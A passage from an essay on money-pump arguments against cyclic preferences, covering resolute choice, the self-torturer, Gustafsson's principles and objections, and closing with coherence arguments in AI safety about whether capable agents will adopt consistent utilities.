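| Repeated offers | pays | may pay | pays | may escape | safe |
| Upfront | safe | safe | pays | pays | safe, if she can resist Gustafsson's proof |
| Deluxe | pays | depends on how she compares bundles | pays | pays, if her choices are independent | depends on how she compares bundles |
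| Three-way | pays, perhaps for a better cup | pays, perhaps for a better cup | pays, perhaps for a better cup | pays, perhaps for a better cup | pays, perhaps for a better cup |
| Lottery ticket | pays 2¢ | pays 2¢ | pays 1¢ | pays 1¢ | pays 1¢ |

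## Whether sticking to a plan protects an agent with cyclic preferences

In the Upfront Money Pump, the trader asks the first coffee drinker (A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A) to pay a small charge to keep A, then offers her B and then C. She pays because she foresees that she would give in later. If she could decide at the start to refuse everything and stick to that decision, she would keep A for free.

Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that a rational agent can stick to a plan, and called this resolute choice. As Rabinowicz describes it, the agent considers the outcomes of all the plans open to it, judges which outcomes are worthy of choice, adopts a plan that leads to one of them and then carries out every step. A naive agent may adopt the same plan but doesn't keep to it.

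The drinker has four plans in the Upfront Money Pump. The last column assumes that she trusts herself to carry out the rest of her plan.

| Plan | She ends with | Where she acts against a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all three offers | A | third offer: she prefers C to A |
| Refuse two, then take C | C | second offer: she prefers B to C |
| Refuse one, then take B | B | first offer: she prefers A− to B |
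| Pay at once | A− | nowhere, if she would otherwise end with B |

Each plan that avoids the charge requires exactly one choice against her preferences.

Being resolute doesn't determine which plan she should adopt. Choosing among A, B and C is as hard when she plans as it was at the counter, and Schwartz's rule would even let her plan to pay, because it permits A−. If her cycle is vicious, no outcome is worthy of choice, so she has no plan to stick to. Rabinowicz points out that McClennen avoids this problem by assuming that every set of options contains at least one worthy choice.

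### What she may remember

Gustafsson rules out resolute choice with a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which holds that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. At the third offer, the drinker can reach only A and C. Her plan to refuse and the cup of B she turned down make no difference, so she should take C, and the rest of the backward induction follows. According to *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?*, McClennen identified separability as an implicit premise of such arguments and questioned it.

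A common objection on internet forums is that the money pump argument assumes an agent without memory. Someone with cyclic preferences over pizza toppings could look over all the trader's offers, choose an outcome in which she avoids being money-pumped, and remember to aim for it.

The objection is partly right. Separability allows the drinker to use her memory as evidence, so if the trader's last cup was cold, she may expect the next one to be cold too. But it doesn't allow her to refuse C because of an old plan or an offer that is no longer available, if the cups themselves are the same either way. She must choose as if she had forgotten the plan but knew everything about the two cups.

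An agent with a ranking loses nothing by choosing without looking back, as long as the offers don't depend on predictions about the agent, because the plan that was best at the start remains best at every later step. But the drinker can gain by looking back, so separability is not a neutral assumption in an argument about her, though it could still be true.

### The self-torturer

The case for planning is easier to see in an example without a trader. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a man who wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring ones. Each week he may try out different settings before returning the dial to where it was. He then either leaves it there or moves it up by one. He gets $10,000 for each increase, which he can never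 reverse.

He prefers each setting to the one below it, because he gets the money and feels no worse. But at 1,000 he would be in such pain that he would gladly give up his $10 million to return to 0. So he has the cycle

0 ≻ 1000 ≻ 999 ≻ … ≻ 1 ≻ 0.

If he is greedy, he reaches the top setting in about 19 years. He may reach it even if he plans ahead. Suppose he knows that the offers will end after 1,000 weeks and that the dial will then stay where it is. He is then in the same position as the drinker whose trader repeats his offers. Refusing once would only leave him one setting lower at the end, with $10,000 less, so he advances every week.

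Quinn's solution is for the self-torturer to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he will prefer the next setting when he gets there.

Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, sets out a reply on behalf of standard decision theory, that a rational self-torturer would not have cyclic preferences. Each extra $10,000 is worth less to him as he gets richer, while the pain keeps growing. Suppose, for illustration, that the money he has at setting n is worth 30√n to him and the pain subtracts n from that value. The net value, 30√n − n, is highest at setting 225, where he has $2.25 million. At setting 1,000 it is about −51, which is worse than never starting. On this view, he should not prefer 226 to 225. Budolfson compares this to how economists calculate the best level of pollution.

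Yet the move from 225 to 226 would make him worse off by only about 0.001 on this scale. Budolfson imagines a technician who starts him at the best setting and gives him a single chance to advance by one. It is hard to call him irrational for accepting $10,000 in return for a change he can't feel, and the same doubt applies to any other stopping point, including one he planned. He might reply that in the original case, one more advance could lead to many others. But if he can stop at 225, he can presumably also stop at 226.

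According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Michael Bratman answers that a planner should consider how he will see things at the end. If preferring the next setting is enough to make him change his plan at setting 225, it will be enough at 226 too, and he will end up at a setting he regrets. This requirement also lets him revise the plan when he learns something. Budolfson thinks the planner would need to do so, because he can't learn what it is like to live with that much pain and money just by trying out a setting.

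Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that an agent with cyclic preferences needs a plan at all. In their example, someone is surfing the web when she should be writing a memo. One more second never makes her late, but she must stop in time. They argue that she only has to stop at some acceptable point, which needn't be fixed beforehand, and that she is permitted to stop then even if continuing would be best at that moment. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum also rejects the idea that there must be a last moment at which he can stop listening to the radio without spoiling his baking.

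Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, calls the usual description of the puzzle very misleading. In that description, a series of rational choices takes the man to a setting that serves his preferences worse than the one he started with. In later work she points out that wherever he stops, he prefers some other setting, so it seems arbitrary to object only when that other setting is the first one. She proposes that he also judges settings by category, such as good or terrible. Neighbouring settings never clearly differ in category, but distant ones do. On her account, a rational series of choices must not end in a lower category than necessary, even if he has to refuse a setting he prefers.

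Thoma (2024) replies in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them* that the self-torturer can avoid torture without such categories by applying the Uncovered-Choice Rule to the whole series. The rule excludes setting 1,000 because a setting with mild pain and plenty of money beats both setting 1,000 and everything that setting 1,000 beats. For the same reason, the rule stops the coffee drinker from planning to end with A−.

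### Acting against a preference

These solutions mostly require the self-torturer to refuse a setting he prefers, which Gustafsson thinks is irrational. He finds six versions of resolute choice in the literature and rejects them all as replies to money pumps. In the most direct version, the coffee drinker keeps A at the third offer even though she prefers C. Gustafsson objects that her preferences between final outcomes already take account of everything she cares about, so nothing else could justify keeping A.

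She might answer that her plan gets her A for free, whereas without it she would have paid the trader and ended with A−. Gustafsson agrees that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan. But by the third offer she can no longer end with A−. She can only choose between A and C, and she prefers C.

McClennen and David Gauthier reply that an agent should follow whichever way of deliberating serves its concerns best, even when a particular act it requires does not. They apply this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You get the money before the time to drink, and you may keep it without drinking. If you foresee that you will have no reason to drink, you will find it hard to form the intention, and you lose the million. A resolute person forms the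 intention, gets the million and drinks. So resolve can help even someone whose preferences contain no cycle. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people find it absurd to drink the toxin once the money is in the bank, and they take the puzzle as evidence against resolute choice.

Thoma has a reply that fits cyclic preferences better. When the drinker chooses from all three cups at once, she prefers another cup to whichever one she takes. If she can still choose rationally from all three, then choosing against a preference is not always irrational. And if we judge her whole series of choices as we judge that single one, keeping A at the third offer is no stranger than taking A when C is also available.

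Gustafsson can answer that only two cups remain at the third offer, and that the agent prefers one of them. The disagreement is then over whether to judge the whole series of choices or each choice separately. The money pump argument can't settle this, because separability is one of its premises.

### Changing the preference or removing the choice

According to Rabinowicz, McClennen holds that adopting a plan changes how an agent evaluates its options. If the drinker plans to stop at B in the standard pump, she will prefer B to A− by the time she gets there, although she preferred A− at the start, so she never has to act against her preferences. Gustafsson replies that this concedes his point, because if she must replace her original preferences to escape the pump, they still seem irrational.

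The change in the agent's preferences can be small, however. In the Upfront Money Pump, she only needs to prefer A to C while she considers the third offer, and she can go back to preferring C afterwards. Bratman has more recently suggested that an agent may be under "rational pressure" to change a preference that conflicts with her plan. But if rationality demands the change, this is close to what Gustafsson wants to prove.

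She could also make herself unable to accept the later offers. Odysseus had his companions tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Similarly, an employee can sign up for a scheme that moves part of her pay into a pension before she can spend it. Gustafsson objects that merely adopting a plan doesn't bind the drinker in this way, because she can still accept C, even if she won't.

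He has a further objection to both versions. If she can change her preferences or remove her later choices by adopting a plan, she has an extra option at the first offer that the trader's scheme did not include. We could add this option to the scheme, but if it costs her more than the trader's charge, she will pay the trader.

Rabinowicz considers a similar objection and rejects it, since "a resolute agent is not a robot". The agent makes a new decision at every offer and could depart from her plan each time, so keeping to it is one of the options in the original scheme. This is a good reply for an agent who relies on willpower, but not for one who says she can't deviate. The point about costs still applies if willpower takes effort. If holding out against C is more unpleasant than losing a cent, she may as well pay the cent.

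### Caring about the plan

The drinker may want to be steadfast. Some defenders treat this as a second-order preference, which motivates her to keep her plan while her preferences among the cups stay the same. Gustafsson objects that if she cares about being steadfast, her overall preferences should already include this. Defenders can accept this objection. Her third choice is then whether to keep A and her resolution or break her resolution by taking C. If she prefers the first option, she can refuse C without any conflict.

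Gustafsson thinks it is irrational for an agent to care about a plan for its own sake, because any reasons she had for adopting it no longer matter at the third offer, and she preferred C to A even when she adopted it. He also thinks it is irrational to care about being pumped for its own sake. If she refuses A− at the end of the standard pump because she could once have kept A for free, she is letting a sunk cost affect her choice.

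In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent has lost nothing when she gets the first offer, so an aversion to being pumped may seem more sensible there. Gustafsson replies that once she refuses this offer, nobody can pump her any more, so the aversion no longer affects what she does and she would go on to take B. Since she can't rationally end up with A, she should treat the chance of keeping it for free as already lost.

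Still, people value keeping their resolutions, and a follower of Hume would not call this irrational. Robert Nozick suggested that people can also give an action symbolic value. The self-torturer might come to see the next advance as standing for all the later ones and so avoid it, just as a dieter might refuse an extra helping because it stands for overeating in general.

Such attitudes can protect an agent, but they do so by changing the outcomes she compares. The drinker who values her resolutions prefers A with her plan intact to C with her plan broken, so she no longer has the preference that led her into trouble. This doesn't show that she would be safe if her preferences were cyclic over outcomes that already included whether she kept her resolutions.

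In the last, more modest version on Gustafsson's list, an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This doesn't help the drinker in the Upfront Money Pump, because she prefers C to A at the third offer, but it can help an agent with preferential gaps. In an example from Broome, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and Abraham cannot compare obeying God with saving his son. He sets out for the mountain and turns back at its foot. Each choice seems defensible by itself, but he would have done better not to set out at all, because he has now damaged his son's trust in him.

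Gustafsson thinks it isn't irrational to drop a plan that one doesn't prefer to follow. Bratman thinks there is some rational pressure to keep a plan as long as there is no problem with it. Bratman's position is more attractive here than in the money pump, because Abraham can keep to his plan without acting against any preference.

### Whether resolve is a requirement

Rabinowicz agrees with McClennen that resolve is useful but denies that rationality requires it. He describes it as a kind of self-control that varies between people, is usually stronger over short periods and can improve with training. What is rational at a given moment depends on what the agent believes and values then. Whether it can control its later choices is one of the facts it has to take into account.

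He recommends what he calls "wise choice", in which an agent considers only the plans it expects to carry out if it adopts them. A drinker who knows she would hold out against C can refuse to pay the trader, but one who knows she would give in should pay. On this view, both are choosing rationally, and whether a plan protects them depends on their psychology.

Rabinowicz compares an irresolute person to a married couple who own things jointly but make decisions separately. Suppose the wife prefers C to A and A to B, while her husband prefers B to C. They start with A. She swaps it for C, he swaps C for B, and she then pays to swap B for A. Neither has cyclic preferences and both know what is happening, but together they lose money. Rabinowicz thinks better coordination would be desirable, but that neither is irrational for lacking it.

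The comparison makes the coffee drinker look more reasonable than she is. The couple lose money because they disagree about B and C. The coffee drinker has the same preferences at every offer, so her earlier and later selves agree about every pair of cups, but she still pays.

### Never completing a pump

Instead of planning, a cyclic agent might refuse to complete a pump. The obvious rule is never to pay for something she gave up or could have kept for free. In the standard pump, a greedy drinker with this rule would swap A for C and C for B, but then refuse to swap B for A−. She pays nothing but ends with B, which she likes less than A.

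A stricter rule works better. It forbids the agent to accept anything she likes less than something she has already given up or turned down. Suppose she otherwise makes every swap she likes.

| Offers | What she does | She ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pump: holds A, offered C, B, A− | takes C, then refuses B and A− because she gave up A | C |
| Upfront pump: holds A, offered A−, B, C | refuses A− and B, then refuses C because she turned down B | A |
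| Café that won't take C back: holds B, offered A, C | takes A, then refuses C because she gave up B | A |

As long as she can always keep what she has, she never ends with something she likes less than her original cup, because she compares everything she accepts with it. She also doesn't need to know what is coming. The drinker with the coffee vouchers, who lost three cents because she couldn't foresee the next offer, would pay one cent for C and then refuse B. The rule also helps the agent with a hundred options, which prefers one to another only if it ranks higher in at least 99 of the 100 aspects. A planner had to look 99 moves ahead to see the danger, but an agent with this rule would simply go from x₁ to x₉₉ and then refuse x₁₀₀, the only option it likes less than x₁. (If a bare majority of aspects were enough for a preference, it would stop at x₅₁, because x₁ ranks above x₅₂ in 51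 aspects.)

The rule also works for the self-torturer. Suppose he can feel a difference of 20 settings but no smaller difference, and that he ignores pain he can't feel. With the values used above, he would advance to 235 and refuse 236, because he prefers 216 to 236. He would stop ten settings above the best one without having chosen a stopping point in advance.

But the rule makes the drinker refuse some harmless trades. Suppose an honest waiter offers her B for A, she declines, and he then offers her C for A. She would have accepted C if he had never offered B, but the rule forbids it. Once all three cups have come up, the rule forbids every further swap among them, since each cup is worse than one of the others. She would therefore have to apply it only within a single series of offers, so that yesterday's coffee doesn't restrict today's. The rule can also leave her with no permissible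 choice. In the Three-Way Money Pump, she picks a pair of cups and then a cup from that pair. If she counts the cups in the other pairs as turned down, the rule forbids both cups in whichever pair she picks.

Gustafsson's objection to acting against a preference applies here too. She prefers cup C but refuses it because she turned down cup B, which she can no longer have. The rule protects her only by violating separability.

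She also still has cyclic preferences, because if the café offers her only A and C on another day, she takes C. But within any one series of swaps, she behaves like someone with a ranking, since she never takes back a cup she has given up or accepts one she has refused. Her choices fit a ranking with C at the top in the standard pump and one with A at the top in the Upfront Money Pump. No single ranking fits both series, because all three cups were available for free in each, and a planner with a ranking would have ended with the same cup both times. So we can't say that the rule has merely given her different preferences.

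## Whether exploitability shows that cyclic preferences are irrational

A trader can take money from the first coffee drinker (A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A) even if she plans ahead, unless she sticks to plans against her own preferences. Rabinowicz calls this claim Exploitability and distinguishes it from Irrationality, the further claim that being exploitable makes her preferences irrational. Since finding the pump with repeated offers, he has accepted only Exploitability. The upfront pump that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz later designed strengthens the case for Exploitability. But even a perfect pump would not settle whether Irrationality is true, because people lose money for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with irrational preferences.

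### From a lost dollar to an irrational preference

Gustafsson links the two claims with a pair of principles. The Principle of Unexploitability forbids knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free. It applies when

- X⁻ is a souring of X, and the agent prefers X to X⁻,
- the agent knows in advance every offer that the trader will make,
- exactly one of the agent's available plans amounts to walking away from all the offers, and it leads to X, and
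- another available plan leads to X⁻.

In that case, the agent must not follow the plan that leads to X⁻. A plan is available if the agent could follow it intentionally, even if she never would. In the Upfront Money Pump, the drinker could end up with A by refusing all three offers. Instead she pays and gets A⁻, which violates the principle even though she is right that she would not have refused all three.

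The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability extends this verdict to people who never meet a trader. According to the principle, a combination of preferences is irrational in every situation if it would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation. With this principle, the argument against the drinker has four steps.

1. In the Upfront Money Pump, her preferences require her to pay for A.
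2. Paying for A violates the Principle of Unexploitability.
3. So there is a possible situation in which her preferences force her to violate a requirement of rationality.
4. So her preferences are irrational, whether or not she is ever in that situation.

Step 1 needs the assumptions from earlier sections. She must be willing to pay a little for what she prefers, ignore options she can no longer reach, and trust her later choices. The trader must also be able to offer the cups in the right order.

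Gustafsson argues that a series of choices can't be irrational unless a choice, belief or preference is wrong at some moment during it. People make their choices one at a time, so a rule against a whole series couldn't guide anyone if it never made any particular choice wrong. In the Upfront Money Pump, the drinker makes only one choice. That choice is correct given her preferences, and she correctly predicts what she would do later, so the fault must lie in the preferences themselves.

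### Why rare traders do not matter

Pettigrew objects that an agent may think it unlikely that she will ever meet such a trader. If money pumps mattered only as a practical risk, this would be a good reason to ignore them. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $3 is an expected loss of 0.03 cents, which is hardly enough to justify changing her preferences. But Gustafsson's argument does not depend on how likely the loss is. He holds that there is no "rational luck", meaning that whether someone is rational should not depend on the situation she happens to be in. Similarly, we think a driver can be careless even if he has never hit anyone.

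Several other objections also rest on treating the pump as a harm. Raymond Burros complained in 1974 that a cyclic agent might lose only a trivial amount. Gustafsson replies, as Schick did, that any payment is enough, because the sign of irrationality is that she paid for something she could have kept. Derek Parfit pointed out that cyclic preferences can also have good effects, and Gustafsson answers that he never claimed they were bad for people. Experiments have found that people do not let traders pump them repeatedly. Gustafsson thinks this supports him if they escape by revising their preferences, since they have then learned the argument's lesson.

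The difference between harm and irrationality is easier to see with a more eccentric trader. Suppose he imposes a $100 fine on everyone whose preferences form a ranking and on no one else. Cyclic preferences would then be more profitable than a ranking. But someone with a ranking has no plan that would let her avoid the fine, so she doesn't violate the Principle of Unexploitability by paying it.

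### Bets against someone who expects to be wrong

Rabinowicz thinks we should judge an attitude both by how well an agent does if she has it and by whether she has good grounds for it. An agent who compares options in several respects may have good grounds for cyclic preferences. If so, he argues, they may not be irrational merely because they can cost her money. He supports this with an example about beliefs.

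The Principle of Reflection requires an agent's present beliefs to match what she expects to believe later. If P is her probability function now and P′ her probability function at some later time, then for any claim H,

P(H | P′(H) = k) = k.

This is a bad rule for someone who expects her judgment to get worse. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one in five chance that someone will brainwash her tonight, and that she will then consider H only 50% likely. Call this event E. On her present evidence, H is 75% likely if E happens. A bookmaker plans to offer her three bets.

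- Bet 1, today: she pays $1 and gets $5 if E happens.
- Bet 2, today: she pays $15 and gets $20 if H is true, with a full refund if E does not happen.
- Bet 3, tomorrow, and only if E has happened: she gets $10 now and pays $20 if H is true.

Each bet is fair by her own probabilities at the time, since 1/5 × 5 = 1, 3/4 × 20 = 15 and 1/2 × 20 = 10. Yet together they cost her a dollar whatever happens.

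| What happens | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E does not happen | −$1 | refund | no offer | −$1 |
| E happens and H is true | +$4 | +$5 | −$10 | −$1 |
| E happens and H is false | +$4 | −$15 | +$10 | −$1 |

Foresight doesn't help her if the bookmaker is persistent and will offer bet 3 even if she refuses the others. She knows she will accept it after the brainwashing. By today's probabilities, bet 3 then loses her $5 on average, and there is a one in five chance of that, so she already expects to lose a dollar. Taking today's bets only turns an expected loss into a certain one. If the bookmaker adds a few cents to each bet to make it attractive, she should take them all.

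If this woman has good evidence that she will be brainwashed, it would be strange to call her irrational for suspecting it. Rabinowicz concludes that exploitability alone does not prove irrationality, and that cyclic preferences may not either.

He admits that one can resist the comparison, because the coffee drinker does not expect her preferences to get worse. This difference matters a great deal. The woman can blame her loss on a mistake that she will make tomorrow and already disowns today, whereas the drinker has no such mistake to blame, since her preferences will be the same tomorrow as they are now. Gustafsson's money pumps also keep the agent's preferences fixed, so his argument doesn't condemn the woman. He gives a similar reply to Brian Hedden, who compares the successive selves of a cyclic agent to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Those players do badly only because they want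 different things.

So Rabinowicz has a good argument against the general claim that anyone open to a sure loss must be irrational, but the comparison does not refute Gustafsson's narrower claim.

### Endless offers

Another objection is that money-pump arguments prove too much, because a trader with infinitely many offers seems able to exploit anyone who likes money. Suppose a customer has cup A, and the trader gives her a dollar each time she accepts an offer. As soon as she refuses one, the trading ends and she keeps the cup and all her dollars. But if she never refuses, she has to give all the dollars back and pay one of her own. (To fit the offers in, he could wait half an hour after the first, a quarter of an hour after the second and so on, and be finished within the hour.)

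At every offer, accepting and then stopping at the next one would leave her a dollar better off than stopping now. If she accepts every offer for this reason, she ends up with A and a dollar less, although she could have kept A for free. There is nothing wrong with preferring more money to less, but if this preference forced her to accept every offer, Gustafsson's principles would count it as irrational.

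Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require the agent to accept every offer. If it did, she would predict at the first offer that she would accept all the others, and so would see that accepting leads to A⁻ and refusing leads to A. She should then refuse, which contradicts the requirement to accept every offer.

To show that she isn't even permitted to accept them all, he needs a stronger rule. Under what he calls preventative backward induction, it is irrational to choose an option that might rationally lead to something worse than anything the alternative might rationally lead to. If she were permitted to accept every offer, then accepting the first might rationally lead to A⁻, while refusing it leads only to A. So she should refuse the first offer, which again contradicts the assumption that she may accept them all.

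Neither proof shows when she should stop. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should walk away with A at once, because any later stopping point would be arbitrary. If she planned to stop after a trillion dollars, she would have no reason to stop there when the time came, and would want to go on for another trillion. She might do better to use a random draw that makes her refuse each offer with a probability of 1 in 1,000. She would then be certain to stop eventually, and would leave with $999 on average. Gustafsson accepts that this would work if she followed the draw, but she would be tempted to draw again when the result was to stop.

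His own suggestion is unappealing because she would turn down free money. But wherever she stops, she could have had another dollar. This is why Gustafsson doesn't treat missing a sure gain as a sign of irrationality, so his Principle of Unexploitability compares what an agent ends up with only to what she would have had if she had walked away from the trader. With that restriction, the endless offers are not a counterexample to the principle.

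### What the argument can take for granted

The restriction raises the question of why walking away should be special. In *Disorderly Preferences*, Andreou (2023) defends cyclic preferences and looks for another way to interpret the money-pump argument.

The argument needs a premise about which results are irrational to bring about. A natural candidate is that it is irrational to end up with one option while preferring another that was available. This premise implies that the drinker's cycle is irrational as soon as all three cups are on the counter, as in Gustafsson's argument from a single choice, so no trades are needed. A money pump built on the premise would also beg the question against people who defend cyclic preferences, who already reject it because they think she may rationally take one of the cups anyway.

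Objecting only to results that are worse than what the agent started with doesn't help much. Andreou finds that restriction arbitrary, both here and in the case of the self-torturer. Her own principle, which Thoma quotes, is that an agent should not end up with an option that differs from another available option in only one respect the agent cares about, and is worse in that respect. This rules out A⁻ when A was available, but not A, B or C. The principle is a much better starting point because a defender of cycles can accept it. Thoma adds that ending up with A⁻ would be irrational even for someone who preferred A⁻ to A, as long as the charge was a real loss to her and nothing else differed. Thoma thinks preferences can misrepresent what a person cares about.

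With the endless offers, however, the customer violates Andreou's principle whatever she does, because wherever she stops, she could have had the same cup and one more dollar. Andreou would have to restrict the principle to finite sets of options, or accept that a person with faultless preferences can be left with no permissible choice.

The second possibility would also undermine Gustafsson's argument. By his principles, the coffee drinker has no permissible choice in the Upfront Money Pump. If she pays, she pays for what she could have kept for free, and if she refuses, she acts against her preference for A⁻ over B. He infers that her preferences are at fault. But this inference would fail if a perfectly rational agent could also have no permissible choice. He can reply that the customer with endless offers is in difficulty simply because she likes money, whereas an agent with a ranking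 would have no difficulty with the three offers in the Upfront Money Pump, so it is reasonable to blame the cycle in the drinker's preferences.

### Keeping the cycle and paying the price

The drinker might say that she cares more about going round her cycle than about the money. If she enjoys the trading, she has no complaint about what it costs her, like the traveller who likes to fly from city to city. But this can't explain her choice in the Upfront Money Pump, where she pays the trader not to offer her any swaps and so never goes round the cycle.

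She might instead stop caring about money. Gustafsson agrees that giving money away isn't irrational if one doesn't prefer having more of it, and his principle condemns only a combination of preferences, which she would then no longer have. But the trader could ask for anything else she would rather keep.

Or she might see the charges as a fair price for her tastes. This reply and the points about rare traders and small losses are sensible if a money pump is a harm, but they fail if it is a sign of inconsistency. The complaint is then that she prefers A to A⁻, could have had A by refusing to trade, and chose A⁻ because of her other preferences.

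Rabinowicz's point about good grounds still holds on this reading. The drinker has a reason for each of her three preferences, and it is not obvious that she must give one up because they conflict when a trader arranges his offers in a certain way. Similarly, an author can have good evidence for every sentence in her book and good evidence that the book contains a mistake, and philosophers disagree about whether she should give up any of these beliefs.

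Andreou and Thoma's alternative survives too. They agree that the drinker should not end up with A⁻, but think she can avoid it without changing her preferences, by sometimes acting against one. According to Gustafsson, Thoma has also questioned whether one view of rationality can support both halves of his argument. Backward induction makes sense if an agent should always pursue what she most prefers among the outcomes still open to her. The ban on paying for what she could have kept makes sense if she should do well by her preferences among the outcomes open at the start. These standards conflict for the coffee drinker, who should pay the trader under the first but not under the second.

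Gustafsson replies that she should meet both standards, and that they never conflict for an agent who conforms to expected utility theory. If her preferences make it impossible to meet both, he argues, that is what is wrong with them. This is a good answer to someone who already accepts both standards. But Rabinowicz can accept just the standard about open outcomes and say that she is right to pay, while Thoma and Andreou can judge the whole series of choices and say that she should refuse. Neither view implies that she must give up her cyclic preferences.

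## Coherence arguments about how capable agents will behave

Writers on AI safety use the money pump to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent will not have cyclic preferences, because it would lose by having them. This is a coherence argument, an argument that an agent violating an axiom of expected utility theory will do worse by its own standards and so will come to satisfy the axiom.

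The prediction does not follow from the claim that cycles are irrational, because a capable agent might keep an irrational preference that never leads to a loss. And if Rabinowicz is right that an agent can have good grounds for a cycle, it might still drop the cycle because of the losses. Gustafsson could set aside the rarity of traders and the small size of the losses because he was only asking what is rational, but someone predicting how agents will behave has to account for both.

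### The pizza eater

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, imagines someone who prefers onion to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza. She pays a penny to have pineapple instead, then accepts a free swap to onion and another to mushroom. She ends up with mushroom pizza, as she would have anyway, but has a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a "dominated strategy" because refusing every swap would have been strictly better. The penny can also stand for the time she spent swapping slices. He credits a similar example to Steve Omohundro, in which someone with cyclic preferences among three Californian cities wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

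Any of the six ways to rank three toppings without ties would have saved her the penny, and Yudkowsky does not try to show which topping she ought to like best. He claims more generally that if an agent avoids a certain kind of plainly self-defeating behaviour, we can describe it as if it had a corresponding kind of consistency. An agent that avoids all such behaviour would act as if it had probabilities and a utility function.

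It need not calculate with them. Yudkowsky's example is Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Robert may find it offensive to put a price on a life. But if he couldn't save more lives by spending the money differently, his choices will fit some constant price per life, apart from complications with options that cost more than he has left.

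### Where the argument needs greedy choice

Robert considers all his options at once when he divides his whole budget, so the example doesn't involve greedy choice. But he already has a goal that ranks every way of spending the money by the number of lives saved. The example shows that he needs consistent prices to achieve this consistent goal. It gives no reason to think that an agent's goals must be consistent.

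Another of Yudkowsky's characters, Alice, has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she is worse off as long as she likes apples, whatever an orange is worth to her. But to predict that she would make these trades, we have to assume that she didn't look ahead.

If the pizza eater knew all three offers in advance, and a refusal ended the trading, she would pay a penny for pineapple and then stop, just as the coffee drinker who plans makes only one swap in the standard pump. John Wentworth writes in *Why Subagents?* that agents with cyclic preferences "provably throw away resources, paying to go in circles", but that proof requires an agent that chooses greedily, accepting each trade it prefers without planning ahead.

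The Upfront Money Pump works on agents that plan, so the coherence argument doesn't have to rely on greedy choice. But it has to assume that capable agents will ignore their earlier plans and the offers they have turned down. It is disputed whether rationality requires this, and predicting that capable agents will behave this way means guessing how someone will build them.

An agent that sticks to plans is also a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim about acting as if one had a utility function. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who has criticised coherence arguments, describes an agent with the coffee drinker's cyclic preferences that plans to stop at B in the standard pump. It keeps B at the last offer and so loses nothing, although it would choose A− over B if those had been its only options from the start. A utility function would have to rank B above A− to fit the first choice and below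 A− to fit the second. One could count "B, as planned" as a separate outcome, but if outcomes may include anything, every pattern of behaviour fits some utility function.

### What the theorems cover

Yudkowsky refers to "a large family of coherence theorems" behind his examples. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in Arbital, the online encyclopedia for which he wrote his essay, suggests more cautiously that "we might be able to prove some kind of theorem" connecting inconsistent orderings with dominated strategies. Thornley reviewed the theorems that people usually cite and argues that none of them states that an agent must either be representable as maximizing expected utility or be liable to pursue dominated strategies.

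The best-known coherence argument is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory, which include transitivity. An agent with cyclic preferences therefore cannot be represented this way, but the theorem does not imply that the agent will lose anything.

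A review of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* defends Yudkowsky by pointing out that he never mentions this theorem and relies on others. He names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility, and that theorem does concern dominated strategies. Roughly, according to the theorem, a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities. But as Thornley points out, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. It may support using probabilities, but it can't be used to argue against cyclic preferences, because it applies only to agents that don't have them.

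One of Thornley's readers offered a theorem that does apply. Let p(X, Y) be the most an agent would pay to switch from X to Y, with a negative number if it would have to receive money. Suppose that no series of switches leading back to its starting point has a positive total price. Then

if p(X, Y) > 0 and p(Y, Z) > 0, then p(Z, X) < 0.

If an agent's payments for trading from X to Y to Z and back to X had a positive total, a trader could collect that total. Thornley accepts this as a theorem but replies that it only rules out cycles, which is much less than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility.

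The reader's theorem is about cycles, which are what matter here, but it applies only to greedy traders, much like the earlier result about prices that do not add up. Its definition of p already includes greedy choice, because the price of a switch depends only on the two options. The agent therefore pays the same price whatever offers came before and whatever will follow.

Thornley's main target is the axiom of completeness. He argues that an agent with preferential gaps can avoid being pumped if it never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has turned down, a rule like the one described earlier. This rule never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided the agent knows the offers, reasons backwards and has transitive strict preferences. But the coffee drinker has to act against a preference to follow it, so Thornley's defence is much stronger for gaps than for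 cycles.

### Noticing the loss

Even a sound theorem about losses would not change anyone's preferences by itself. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, lists three ways agents could come to have more consistent preferences: an agent might reform its own preferences, the process that creates the agent might make them more consistent, or consistent agents might outcompete others.

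For an agent to reform itself, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) suggests roughly four conditions:

- it can detect the inconsistency,
- it stands to lose enough to make the problem a priority,
- the possibility of loss motivates it to become consistent, and
- it can change its own preferences.

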